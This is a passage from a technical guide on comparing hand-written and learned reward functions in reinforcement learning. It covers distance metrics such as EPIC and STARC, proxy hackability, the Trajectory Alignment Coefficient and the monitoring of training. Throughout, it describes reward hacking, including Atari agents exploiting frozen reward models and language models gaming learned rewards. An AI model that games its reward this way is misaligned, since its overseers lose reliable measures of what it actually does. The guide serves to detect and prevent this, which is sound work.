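It is *complete* if there is a positive constant $L$ such that, for any two rewards, at least one such pair of policies has

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \ge L\,\Delta_1\,d$$

(The full definition of completeness also sets the distance to 0 when neither reward distinguishes any policies.)

If a distance metric is sound, a small enough distance rules out a large loss. This guarantee covers any two policies, so it applies to an agent whose training stops early as well as to a perfect optimiser. If the metric is complete, a large distance means that some policy change that doesn't lower the second reward loses a substantial part of the first, though training may never make that change. The constants in these guarantees depend on the environment, and the theorems don't give practical values for them, so an engineer can't convert a STARC distance of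 0.3 into a percentage of lost performance.

Any two distances that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors. Skalse and colleagues therefore think STARC essentially settles how to measure the difference between rewards, at least in environments with finitely many states and actions.

### The dispute over EPIC's guarantee

Skalse and colleagues extend EPIC's bound to any pair of policies, but they prove that EPIC is neither sound nor complete. They object to the term $\|R\|_2$, which measures the size of the numbers in the reward function. Those numbers can be very large even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same reward.

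In the three-state world, adding 100 to both the intended and the hand-written reward for the impossible move from A to C changes neither agent's behaviour, and the agent with the hand-written reward still loops at B. But the large number they share makes the rewards look more alike, so the EPIC distance falls from 0.50 to 0.024. The regret bound still holds and changes little, from 249 to about 237, because $\|R\|_2$ grows by about the same factor as the distance shrinks. An engineer who looked only at the distance would wrongly conclude that the hand-written reward had become much better.

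Real rewards could have this problem without any impossible moves. Suppose two rewards for a delivery robot both contain a large term for the weather, which the robot can't affect. The shared term would raise the correlation between the canonical rewards and hide a disagreement about where to take the parcels.

EPIC's distance makes more sense if the environment may change. If the agent could later go from A to C, going there would be its most valuable action under both rewards because of the extra 100. Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC to give a single distance that applies even in environments nobody has tested yet. Skalse and colleagues reply that an engineer can compute STARC with the new environment's transitions, but this requires access to that environment.

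The EPIC distance between two rewards can also be positive when their difference doesn't matter in any environment. Suppose an action can lead to two states. One reward gives 1 for the first state and a tiny positive amount for the second, another reward swaps the two numbers, and both give 0 for everything else. Under both rewards, the agent should take that action as often as possible in any environment, but their EPIC distance is positive.

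STARC's guarantee is more useful for finding a failure in the environment where the agent is training, because it compares the loss with what the agent could have earned there. EPIC is a better first check on a reward that people plan to use in several environments.

### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues compared the methods in random environments with 32 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.95. Each action could lead to only about five states. They generated pairs of random rewards and took 16 steps from one to the other, so that the comparisons included similar rewards as well as unrelated ones, which produced 49,152 pairs. For each pair, they found the best policy for each reward, measured its regret under the other reward as a fraction of the possible range, and averaged the two results.

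They also varied the *norm*, the rule for combining many numbers into one overall size, in both the normalisation and the final distance. The table shows the correlation between distance and regret.

| Canonicalisation | With Euclidean norms | With the best norms tested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.876 |
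| STARC, using VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 |

With Euclidean norms, a linear fit on STARC distance explains about 73 percent of the variation in regret, compared with 61 percent for EPIC. VAL also did better than EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of 42 combinations of norms. But with the best norms, DARD came close to STARC, and a version of VAL that doesn't remove redistribution had the highest correlation. These versions of DARD and VAL used a norm that weights transitions by their probability, which gives impossible transitions no weight. Much of STARC's advantage over EPIC and DARD probably comes from ignoring impossible transitions too. A poor choice of norms lowered the correlation far more than choosing EPIC over STARC did, and in the worst case it reduced EPIC's correlation to 0.052.

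The random rewards gave arbitrary values to impossible transitions, as a learned network might but a careful hand-written formula wouldn't. The experiment also measured regret only for the best policies, although soundness applies to every pair of policies. Its correlations are good evidence for ranking rewards with STARC, but they come from tiny artificial worlds where exact calculation is possible.

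The result for Reacher, the simulated robot arm, is less encouraging. Its states are continuous, so Skalse and colleagues had to estimate $V^\pi$ with a neural network and estimate the distances from samples. They compared the original reward with four others.

| Other reward | Distance it should have | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original with potential shaping | 0 | 0.90 |
| Original plus a less important second target | Small | 1.26 |
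| Random | About 1.41 | 1.38 |
| Original with its sign reversed | 2 | 1.71 |

The distances are in the right order, but two equivalent rewards appear to be 0.90 apart. Skalse and colleagues attribute this to noise, which increases the estimate because the calculation adds up absolute values. That doesn't explain why the distance for the reversed reward is too low. Independent errors in the two rewards would explain both results, since such errors would pull every estimate towards 1.41, the distance between unrelated rewards.

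An engineer who rejected every reward with a distance above 0.5 would have rejected a perfect one here. A threshold is useful only if it is set by comparison with known cases in the same environment, such as a shaped copy, a random reward and a reversed copy. In Reacher, an equivalent reward has a distance of 0.90, and the reward with the second target is closer to the random reward than to the shaped copy.

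Nyanhongo and colleagues object to the amount of computation STARC needs. Engineers compare rewards directly to avoid training policies, but estimating a value function is also iterative and can take about as much computation as finding a good policy. They regard STARC's improvement in correlation with regret as marginal and prefer methods based only on samples. STARC does work with any fixed policy $\pi$, including a random one, so it doesn't require a search for good behaviour. But the engineer still needs a separate value function for each reward, and Reacher shows how much error the estimates can introduce. STARC is therefore most attractive for small environments, or for a final check on a few rewards already screened with EPIC.

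### Proxies that can never be hacked

If an agent can randomise freely, a proxy will rank at least two policies in the opposite order from the intended reward, unless the proxy is constant or ranks all policies exactly as the intended reward does. This is the theorem by Skalse and colleagues from the first section. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* calls a pair of rewards unhackable if they never rank two policies in opposite orders. An engineer therefore generally can't avoid these measurements by finding a simpler proxy that is unhackable.

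The argument is simplest if the agent can toss a coin at the start and then stick to one of two policies. Two unhackable rewards that each distinguish between some policies must share a best policy and a worst policy. Suppose the best scores 10 and the worst scores 0 under both rewards, while a third policy scores 4 under the intended reward and 6 under the proxy. An even coin toss between the best and worst scores 5 under both, so it beats the third policy under the intended reward but loses to it under the proxy. Such reversals are impossible only if every policy falls at the same point between worst and best under both rewards. The theorem also covers agents that can't choose a policy by an initial coin toss, though the proof is harder.

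Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen to show what changes when the set of policies is restricted. The intended reward is 1 for each room cleaned. If the robot can't randomize over which rooms to clean, it has only eight policies, and a proxy that ignores the kitchen is unhackable because ignoring one room can create a tie but can't reverse a ranking. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the intended reward ranks them the other way round.

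Randomness makes even the first proxy hackable. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, while another cleans both the attic and the kitchen 90% of the time and otherwise does nothing. On average, they earn 1 and 0.9 under the proxy, but 1 and 1.8 under the intended reward.

Ignoring differences in importance can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable as long as the robot can't randomise. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy wrongly favours cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2.5 together, over cleaning only the kitchen.

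For any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the intended reward. Skalse and colleagues construct one by gradually changing the intended reward until two policies tie, just before they would swap places in the ranking. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because both sets still allow small continuous changes in the probability of each action, which most training methods make.

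An engineer should expect to find some pair of policies that the hand-written reward and the learned reward rank differently, but the pair alone is weak evidence of a serious fault. Skalse and colleagues point out that optimisation may never reach those policies, and that a behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high intended reward is usually harmless. They cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in which optimising hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Skalse and colleagues also suggest counting a reversal in ranking only if it lowers the intended reward by more than a chosen amount.

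The definition by Laidlaw and colleagues is narrower still, since it compares only the proxy's best policy with a reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe it as less strict than the definition that considers every pair of policies. A proxy can pass the narrower definition while ranking many other policies wrongly.

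## Finding the disagreement and deciding which reward is wrong

A distance is a single number for a whole data set, so an engineer who measures a large one still has to find the behaviour responsible. In the three-state world, subtracting the canonical learned reward from the canonical hand-written one was enough to find it. The difference was 2 for every move into B and −1 for every other move, so the engineer should look at B first. The hand-written reward is higher for moves into B, so an agent trained on it is more likely to seek B out than one trained on the learned reward. But the subtraction can't show whether the hand-written reward is too high for B or the learned reward is too low.

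### Plots and contested pairs

Larger tasks have too many transitions to list, but an engineer can add up each reward over stretches of behaviour and plot one total against the other. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) did this for nine Atari games, with the game's own score as the hand-written reward. It used stretches of 25 steps (under two seconds of play) and 1,000 steps. If the two rewards differ only by a constant and a change of scale, every point falls on a straight line. Points far from the line mark the stretches the engineer should watch.

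In Q\*bert, where the player scores by covering tiles, the reward model fitted to human comparisons failed to distinguish between covering one tile and covering two in a short clip. Over 1,000 steps, its totals correlated well with the score. Potential shaping without discounting can cause the same pattern, because all but the first and last potentials cancel while the reward totals keep growing. Disagreement that disappears over longer stretches is therefore weak evidence that the rewards specify different goals. It can still cause trouble, because in some games an agent can exploit rewards that come at slightly the wrong moment.

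A reward model can also look better in the plots than its training loss would suggest. In Enduro, a racing game, the loss was more than four times the lowest achievable value. This was because the score rises continuously with speed, so near-identical clips can differ by a point. The model missed those small differences but learned the effect of crashes, and its total reward followed the score closely.

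To get a question that a person can answer, the engineer needs two trajectories that the rewards rank in opposite order. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* describes a way to choose them. For each pair of trajectories, its program computes the smallest and largest difference in return, $\ell$ and $u$, across all sets of reward weights that fit the answers so far. If $\ell$ and $u$ have opposite signs, some of those weights rank the pair differently from others, and the pair's score is $u - \ell$. If they have the same sign, all of the weights rank the pair in the same order, so the score is 0, even if $\ell$ is 1 and $u$ is 10,000. The program then presents the pair with the highest score as the next question.

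With only two proxies, the engineer can put their returns on a common scale, keep the pairs of behaviours that they rank in opposite order, and start with the largest gaps. In the three-state world, the formula gives 6 for looping at B and 4.29 for repeating the circuit, while the learned reward gives −2 and 1.43. Looping scores 1.71 higher than the circuit under the formula but 3.43 lower under the learned reward, so a person should compare those two behaviours.

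The program in that paper shows its judge only pairs of trajectories that differ in at most two features, which should be easier to judge. It invents the trajectories by drawing a total for each feature from a plausible range. This avoids running an agent, but some of the trajectories may be physically impossible. The judges in the experiments were a known reward function and a language model, so it is unclear how well people would judge such cases.

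### Looking inside the learned reward

An engineer can read the terms of a hand-written reward but has to probe a learned reward network. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) did this with maps of which parts of an image affect the predicted reward. A gradient saliency map shows how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and an occlusion map shows how much it changes when each region is blurred in turn. The researchers used the maps to guess what a network might be computing, then tested their guesses on hand-made images.

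One of their networks learned the reward for a small grid game, in which the agent gets 1 for reaching a goal block in one of two corners. On ordinary play, its output closely matched the true reward. But the saliency map showed that the output depended very little on the image from before the move, which is needed to tell where the goal had been. The researchers guessed that the network was giving 1 whenever no goal was visible, since the agent covers the goal on arrival. When they deleted the goal from the image, the network gave nearly 1 instead of 0. When they added a second goal and put the agent on one of the two, it gave nearly 0 instead of 1.

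This mistake did surprisingly little harm. In a version of the game with goals in both corners, the network gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 everywhere else. Reaching a goal was still the best choice, and policies trained on the network did almost as well as those trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues point out that the network would fail badly if the game contained an object that removed the goals, because the agent would learn to touch that object. An engineer who finds a strange dependence still has to check whether it changes which behaviour scores best.

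Some of the strangeness in a learned reward may be shaping. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, remove as much of it as they can before plotting the reward. Their program searches for the potentials that minimise a cost such as

$$\mathbb{E}\left|R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\right|$$

which favours rewards that are 0 on most transitions. Another version of the cost favours rewards that change little from one step to the next. In a grid of 100 squares, the researchers disguised a simple goal reward with random potentials, and the program recovered something close to the original.

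The same search can simplify the difference between two proxies once they are on a common scale. In the three-state world, the formula minus the learned reward is 2 for going from A to B, 4 for staying at B, 0 for going from B to C and 4 for going from C to A. With the best potentials, the difference is 2.57 for staying at B and 0 for the other three transitions. Subtracting the canonical rewards is less precise because it also marks the harmless reward for going from A to B.

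In mountain car, a task where a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill, Jenner and Gleave's learned rewards were still noisy after the search. The search had made shaped versions of the true reward simple and free of noise, so they concluded that the remaining noise was probably real error in the learned rewards. An alternative is to learn the reward in a form people can read, such as a decision tree, but *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) warns that this can reduce performance.

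### The chance that the formula is at fault

When two rewards disagree, the one an expert wrote may be the wrong one. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write reward programs for a racing game and compared them with the expert-designed reward behind GT Sophy, a champion-level racing agent. The similarity between a program's rewards and the expert's was barely correlated with how well the program's agent raced (−0.18 with finishing position, where lower positions are better). These agents were only partly trained, but three of the system's ten final agents placed better on average than GT Sophy.

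A better guide is how often each reward makes mistakes. Suppose both give yes-or-no verdicts, as when a rule-based checker and a learned grader each pass or fail an answer. Let $h$ be the probability that the hand-written verdict is wrong and $l$ the probability that the learned one is. The verdicts differ when exactly one of them is wrong. If the errors are independent, the probability that the hand-written reward is at fault in a disagreement is

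$$\frac{h(1-l)}{h(1-l) + l(1-h)}$$

If the hand-written reward is wrong 5 percent of the time and the learned reward 20 percent, only the hand-written one is wrong in $0.05 \times 0.8$, or 4 percent of cases, and only the learned one is wrong in $0.2 \times 0.95$, or 19 percent. They disagree in 23 percent of cases. The hand-written reward is wrong in 4/23 of those, or about 17 percent, so the engineer should suspect the learned reward.

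Now suppose an agent trains on the hand-written reward and finds its weak points, so that the reward is wrong about 40 percent of the agent's current behaviour. Only the hand-written reward is wrong in 32 percent of cases, and only the learned reward is wrong in 12 percent. The two therefore disagree in 44 percent of cases, and the hand-written reward is the wrong one in about 73 percent of those disagreements. An engineer who relied on the old error rates would blame the wrong reward in almost three out of four disagreements.

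The rise in disagreements from 23 to 44 percent doesn't show which reward got worse. Disagreements would have risen just as much if the hand-written reward's error rate had stayed at 5 percent while the learned reward's rose from 20 to about 43 percent. The hand-written reward would then be wrong in only 6 percent of disagreements. The engineer has some reason to suspect the reward that the agent is training on, since optimisation tends to raise that reward's errors. But the agent's new behaviour may also be unlike anything in the learned reward's training data, so the engineer needs fresh judgements of that behaviour.

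### When the errors are shared

The calculation also fails if the two rewards tend to make the same mistakes. When both verdicts are wrong, they agree, so shared errors reduce the number of disagreements.

| Hand-written reward wrong | Learned reward wrong | Both wrong | Disagreements | Hand-written reward at fault in a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 1% (independent) | 23% | 17% |
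| 5% | 20% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| 40% | 20% | 8% (independent) | 44% | 73% |
| 40% | 20% | 18.5% | 23% | 93% |

The top and bottom rows both have a disagreement rate of 23 percent. An engineer who assumed the errors were independent could see that rate before and after training and conclude that nothing had changed, although the hand-written reward's error rate had risen from 5 to 40 percent.

Michaud and colleagues found that their reward network for the Atari game Seaquest relied mainly on the score display in the image. If a game's score rewards the wrong thing, a learned reward that reads the score will do the same, and comparing the two won't reveal the fault. Ibarz and colleagues covered the display with a black background to keep their reward model from reading it. But in most of their experiments, a program used the game score to choose the preferred clip, so any fault in the score could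 still pass into the reward model.

The engineer can avoid assuming any error rates by having people judge a random sample of the disagreements. If they find the formula wrong in 36 of 50 cases, it is at fault in about 72 percent of disagreements, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 60 to 84 percent. They should also judge a sample of agreements, because shared errors appear only there. In the bottom row of the table, both rewards are wrong in about 24 percent of agreements, so a sample of 50 would almost certainly include some shared errors. In the top row, the rate is 1.3 percent, and a sample of 50 would contain none about half the time.

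Numerical rewards make it harder to decide which reward is wrong, because the two can disagree when both are wrong. The formula might give 10 for a trip that deserves 5, while the learned reward gives 0.

### Cases from Atari games

In the Atari experiments, a learned reward sometimes trained better agents than the game score did, and sometimes much worse ones. In Enduro, where the player has to overtake other cars, Christiano and colleagues found that an agent trained on human comparisons reached a higher game score than one trained directly on the score with the A3C algorithm. An untrained agent rarely overtakes a car by accident, so the score gave it little to learn from, while the raters favoured any progress towards overtaking.

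This doesn't show that the score had the wrong goal. The researchers judged both agents by that score, and a different algorithm, DQN, trained on the score and did about as well as the agent trained on the reward learned from humans. The learned reward was easier to learn from, at least in the single run with human raters. Something similar happened with Ant, a simulated walking robot. Its hand-written reward included a bonus for staying upright, and the researchers also told raters to prefer clips where the robot was upright. The raters' preferences were more useful for training than the bonus.

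Ibarz and colleagues found failures in the learned reward. They froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents learned to exploit the reward model, so the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed. Christiano and colleagues had seen a milder case in Pong when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, playing endless, repetitive volleys. In both studies, the learned reward failed on behaviour that was missing from its data.

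When the comparisons came from people, Ibarz and colleagues considered four explanations for a low game score:

- The reward model might fit the comparisons badly.
- The agent might fail to maximise the learned reward.
- The raters might make mistakes.
- The raters might want something other than a high score.

The researchers could largely rule out a bad fit as the cause of the disagreement, because the same kind of reward model followed the score well in most games when a program supplied the comparisons. They also corrupted the program's answers at different rates to measure the effect of mistakes. Human raters made mistakes in 5 to 10 percent of comparisons, and errors at that rate did serious harm only in Montezuma's Revenge.

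The raters' goals explained much of the rest. In Pong and Breakout, the human rater cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by letting the ball drop and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the rater penalised deaths, which the score doesn't, and the agent became passive. The rater may have noticed something that the score leaves out, but presumably didn't want a passive agent either, so the learned reward was a poor proxy for the rater's goal as well as for the score.

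### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

When two proxies disagree, new human judgements can serve as a third source of evidence. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) for comparing a reward with such judgements. A person ranks some trajectories, and the engineer ranks the same trajectories by their return under the reward. The coefficient is

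$$\frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings and $Q$ the number in opposite orders. $X_0$ counts pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ counts pairs tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

The example is a simple driving task with four items to rank. One is a gamble between two trajectories, and the reward ranks this gamble by its average return.

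| Item | Return | Rank under the reward | Person's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Safe trip 90% of the time, crash 10% | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four items make six pairs. Five are in the same order in both rankings, and one is reversed, because the person would rather stay parked than accept a 10 percent risk of crashing. With no ties, the coefficient is $(5-1)/6$, or about 0.67. If the reward gave 0 for a crash instead of −50, it would no longer distinguish a crash from a parked car. Then $P$ would be 4, while $Q$ and $X_0$ would each be 1, and the coefficient would fall to $3/\sqrt{6 \times 5}$, or about 0.55.

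This reward favours driving a car that crashes on one trip in ten, despite its coefficient of 0.67. TAC counts every reversed pair equally, so the engineer should look at which pairs are reversed as well as the total. The reward's scale doesn't affect TAC. Potential shaping doesn't either, provided the trajectories in each pair have the same starting state or the same distribution of starting states.

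The engineer can calculate TAC between each proxy and a person's ranking, and between the two proxies. Suppose that in the three-state world, one trajectory from B repeats the circuit, a second goes round once and then stays, and a third stays from the start. A person who wants the agent to reach C repeatedly would rank them in that order. The learned reward gives them 1.43, 1 and −2, which matches the person's order, so its TAC is 1. The formula gives them 4.29, 4.5 and 6, which reverses the order, so its TAC is −1. The TAC between the two proxies is also −1, but only the person's ranking shows that the formula is wrong. That ranking has to be new, because if the engineer reuses the comparisons that trained the learned reward, that reward will have a high TAC even if the original raters were mistaken.

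How accurate each kind of reward is depends on the task. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, a language model wrote a formula from a detailed description of a known reward for giving insulin to a diabetes patient. The formula's TAC against the known reward was only 0.21, while a reward fitted to a language model's preferences, based on the same description, reached 0.84. When the goal was to maximise average traffic speed, the formula reached 1.00 and the learned reward 0.97. The accuracy of learned rewards varies just as widely across methods and tasks. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) compares five ways of learning a reward, and their TACs for a simulated running cheetah range from 0.02 to 0.88. The best method on that task reached only 0.35 on one where a humanoid has to stand up.

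### How many judgements, and how good they are

Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking different kinds of trajectories, such as those from agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry Thirsty, the grid world with food and water, coefficients based on 12 trajectories correlated highly with those based on 1,200. A full ranking of 12 trajectories contains 66 pairs, which one person can manage.

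Ma and colleagues needed more preferences in their racing game. A reward's TAC did comfortably better than chance at predicting which agents a vision-language model would prefer after training, but only when it was calculated from about 100 preferences. The 400 test preferences included those used to calculate the coefficients, so the true requirement may be higher. Their system had used TAC to discard unpromising rewards after collecting at most 40 preferences, and they concluded that this step had probably not helped much.

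They also measured how reliable the judges were. People familiar with the game agreed with one another on 79 percent of pairs, and the vision-language model agreed with them on 74 percent. If every pair had a right answer and people made independent mistakes, 79 percent agreement would mean each person was wrong about 12 percent of the time. A majority of three people would be wrong only about 4 percent of the time, so it is worth adding a few judges for the pairs that matter most.

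### Two user studies

In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues tested TAC on 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners, who chose between two rewards for Hungry Thirsty, given an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. Each practitioner tried all the conditions. With only the reward functions and the ranking, they chose the reward that trained better agents 65 percent of the time. This rose to 93 percent when they also saw each reward's TAC, and to 95 percent when they saw both TAC and a plot of the two rankings. Their average workload rating fell from 3.19 to below 2 on a seven-point scale. They took about half as long with TAC but no plot, though that difference was not statistically significant.

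The "expert" in this study was the task's own performance measure, which the researchers also used to judge the trained agents. The experiment therefore shows that TAC helps people use a correct ranking, but it provides less evidence about what happens when the ranking comes from a fallible person.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used human judgements and a harder task. Eleven practitioners adjusted eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of clips, and the practitioners saw 15 of those pairs. All eleven could see how their current weights scored each trajectory, but only six also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC).

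| Result | With TAC (6 people) | Without TAC (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate of landing on the pad | 63% | 20% |
| Standard error | 18 points | 20 points |
| Average number of weight adjustments | 44 | 50 |

The people with TAC also reported a 30 percent lower workload. The difference in landings was statistically significant ($p = 0.042$ in a one-sided test), but the groups were very small. An average of 20 percent with a standard error of 20 points is what we would see if one of the five people had written an excellent reward and the other four had failed completely. The control group could already check every pair, so the benefit apparently came from having a single number to improve.

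The same group turned TAC into a training objective, Soft-TAC, by replacing the count of correctly ordered pairs with a smooth function. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, they fitted the reward's weight on forward progress to 1,429 preferences for faster laps. Soft-TAC gave a weight of 7.0 and the usual Bradley–Terry fitting gave 0.5 on the same data, compared with a hand-written weight of 1.0. Agents trained with the Soft-TAC weight were fastest, averaging about 271 seconds per lap, compared with 276 for the hand-written weight and 278 for Bradley–Terry. A learned reward can therefore disagree with a formula because of the fitting method, even when the preferences are sound. An engineer who trains on TAC needs to check the result against judgements not used in training, since the reward will already fit the ones that were.

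### Patterns and checks

The table lists patterns that an engineer may find when comparing the two rewards, with the most likely explanation and a check for each.

| Pattern | Likely culprit | Check that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The rewards differ over short stretches but agree over long ones | Shaping or timing, with no conflict over the goal | Remove shaping, then look for agents that exploit badly timed rewards |
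| The formula's score rises while the learned reward falls, on behaviour that raters have often judged | The formula | Have new judges compare the current behaviour with earlier behaviour |
| The learned reward rises while the formula's score falls, on behaviour missing from the learned reward's data | The learned reward | Collect comparisons of that behaviour and refit the model |
| Training on the learned reward gives a better result even by the formula's own measure | A formula that is hard to learn from | Train on the formula with another algorithm or better shaping |
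| The learned reward depends on something irrelevant, such as a score display | The learned reward, possibly through causal confusion | Edit that part of the input, then test whether the best behaviour changes |
| The learned reward penalises something that the formula ignores | A gap in the formula, or raters with a different goal | Show examples to the people concerned and ask which outcome they want |
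| The agent does badly on both rewards | The training of the agent | Score a known good trajectory to confirm that both rewards prefer it |
| The rewards agree, but new judges rank the behaviour differently | An error that both rewards share | Have people who worked on neither reward judge a random sample of agreements |

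## Watching the gap during training

Training changes what a disagreement between the two rewards means. The agent is trained on one reward and searches for behaviour that earns a high score from it, including behaviour that this reward scores too highly. The agent does not search for the other reward's mistakes.

### How selection finds errors

In best-of-n sampling, a simple kind of optimisation, a system produces n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose each answer has a quality and two errors, all drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The hand-written score is the quality plus the first error, and the learned score is the quality plus the second. The program selects on the hand-written score.

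| Answers to choose from | Winner's hand-written score | Winner's true quality | Winner's learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Quality and the hand-written reward's error vary equally, so each supplies half of the winner's hand-written score. The learned score rises only as much as the quality, because the program didn't select on the learned reward's error. A difference of 1.77 between the two scores on one random answer could come from error in either reward, but an average difference of 1.77 over many winners, each chosen from 100 answers, is the hand-written reward's overestimate.

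*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula for this overestimate:

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from real quality, and $\kappa$ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are answers. For 100 answers, this is $0.5 \times 1.41 \times 2.51$, or 1.77. The effect is also known as the optimizer's curse. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives the example of a company that always invests in the project with the highest predicted return and consistently earns less than predicted. Aouad and colleagues found that optimising language models against reward models closely resembles choosing among normal draws with noisy feedback.

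The gap shrinks if the rewards share errors. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the winner out of 100 has a learned score of 2.66, and the gap of 0.89 is only half of the overestimate.

In the table, quality keeps rising as the gap widens, so a wider gap doesn't show that further optimisation is harmful. Whether quality eventually falls depends on how often very large errors occur. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves this for independent errors when quality has an upper and a lower limit. With normal errors, more samples keep helping. With Laplace errors, which are more often large, quality levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, quality returns to that of a random answer, because an extreme score then almost always comes from an extreme error. If the errors vary most for bad answers, even normal errors can make the highest-scoring answer worse than a random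 one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) simulated up to 65,536 samples and found steady improvement with normal errors, but no significant improvement with errors from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution.

A reward's average accuracy is a poor guide to these failures, as it was to regret. When the highest-scoring of 64 answers is chosen, about half of the winners come from the top 1 percent of scores. However, Gui and colleagues found few failures among real answers. In one test, they showed a reward model only the answers to mathematics questions, without the questions. The share of correct winners peaked with 4 answers to choose from and was 6 percentage points lower with 256. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) uses a constructed example to show that holding back test data isn't a reliable safeguard either.

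### What to log

At regular checkpoints, the engineer should remove shaping from both rewards, put them on a common scale, and record the average of each on the current policy's behaviour. The scale can use each reward's mean and standard deviation on the reference policy's behaviour. The engineer should also record the correlation between the two rewards on the current policy's behaviour and on the reference policy's. The correlation on the reference policy's behaviour stays fixed if neither reward changes, so a change in it points to a refitted reward model or a logging fault.

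Suppose the learned reward in the three-state world gives 3 for entering C and 0 otherwise. The agent trains on the designer's formula, which also gives 3 for entering B, and gradually learns to stay in B.

| Chance of staying at B | Formula, average per step | Learned reward, average per step | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (reference policy) | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 2.75 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
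| 100% | 3 | 0 | Undefined |

The fourth thing to log is the share of new gains that the second reward rejects. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, call one version of this the capture index:

$$1 - \frac{\text{gain in the second reward}}{\text{gain in the reward used for training}}$$

The index is 0 if the second reward shows the whole gain, 1 if it shows none of it, and above 1 if the second reward has fallen. In the three-state world, the index is 2 from the second row onwards. In the best-of-n example, it is 0.5 for any number of answers even though quality keeps improving, so a rise in the index is a better warning than a high value.

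Wang, Du and colleagues trained small language models against learned rewards and measured quality with two larger reward models. In one run, the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. Measured quality stopped improving at about step 370, so nearly all of the later gain in the learned reward was error. This is hard to see in an index for the whole run, which includes the real early gains, so the engineer should also calculate the index between recent checkpoints.

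Many teams already track the KL divergence between the current policy and its starting point. Wang, Tian and colleagues object in their survey of reward hacking that KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved but not whether the change is good. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45. Over the same steps, accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50 to 33 percent, while the KL divergence was still below 0.01. The paper also reports a rolling correlation between the proxy and true rewards, which stayed near zero during training and was often negative.

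### How false alarms arise

Correlation can fall because the agent has become consistently good. Suppose quality has a variance of 1 on the reference policy's behaviour, and each reward has an independent error with a variance of 0.25. The correlation between the rewards is $1/1.25$, or 0.8. If training removes most of the bad behaviour and the variance of quality drops to 0.1, the correlation becomes $0.1/0.35$, or about 0.29, though neither reward has become less accurate. The average of each reward will have risen, so the engineer needs both averages alongside the correlation.

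Ratios cause false alarms when the gains are small. If the training reward has risen by only 0.02 standard deviations, sampling noise can put the capture index almost anywhere. Wang, Du and colleagues calculate it only once the gain reaches 0.25. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, tested a simple threshold on the ratio of proxy to true reward, and only 42 percent of its alarms were correct. Their correlation detector raises an alarm when the correlation over 50 steps drops more than 0.5 below the level expected from early training. About 79 percent of its alarms were correct, and it caught 83 percent of the cases that experts had labelled as proxy optimisation. But these detectors had access to a defined true objective, and using a second proxy in its place would add that proxy's own errors.

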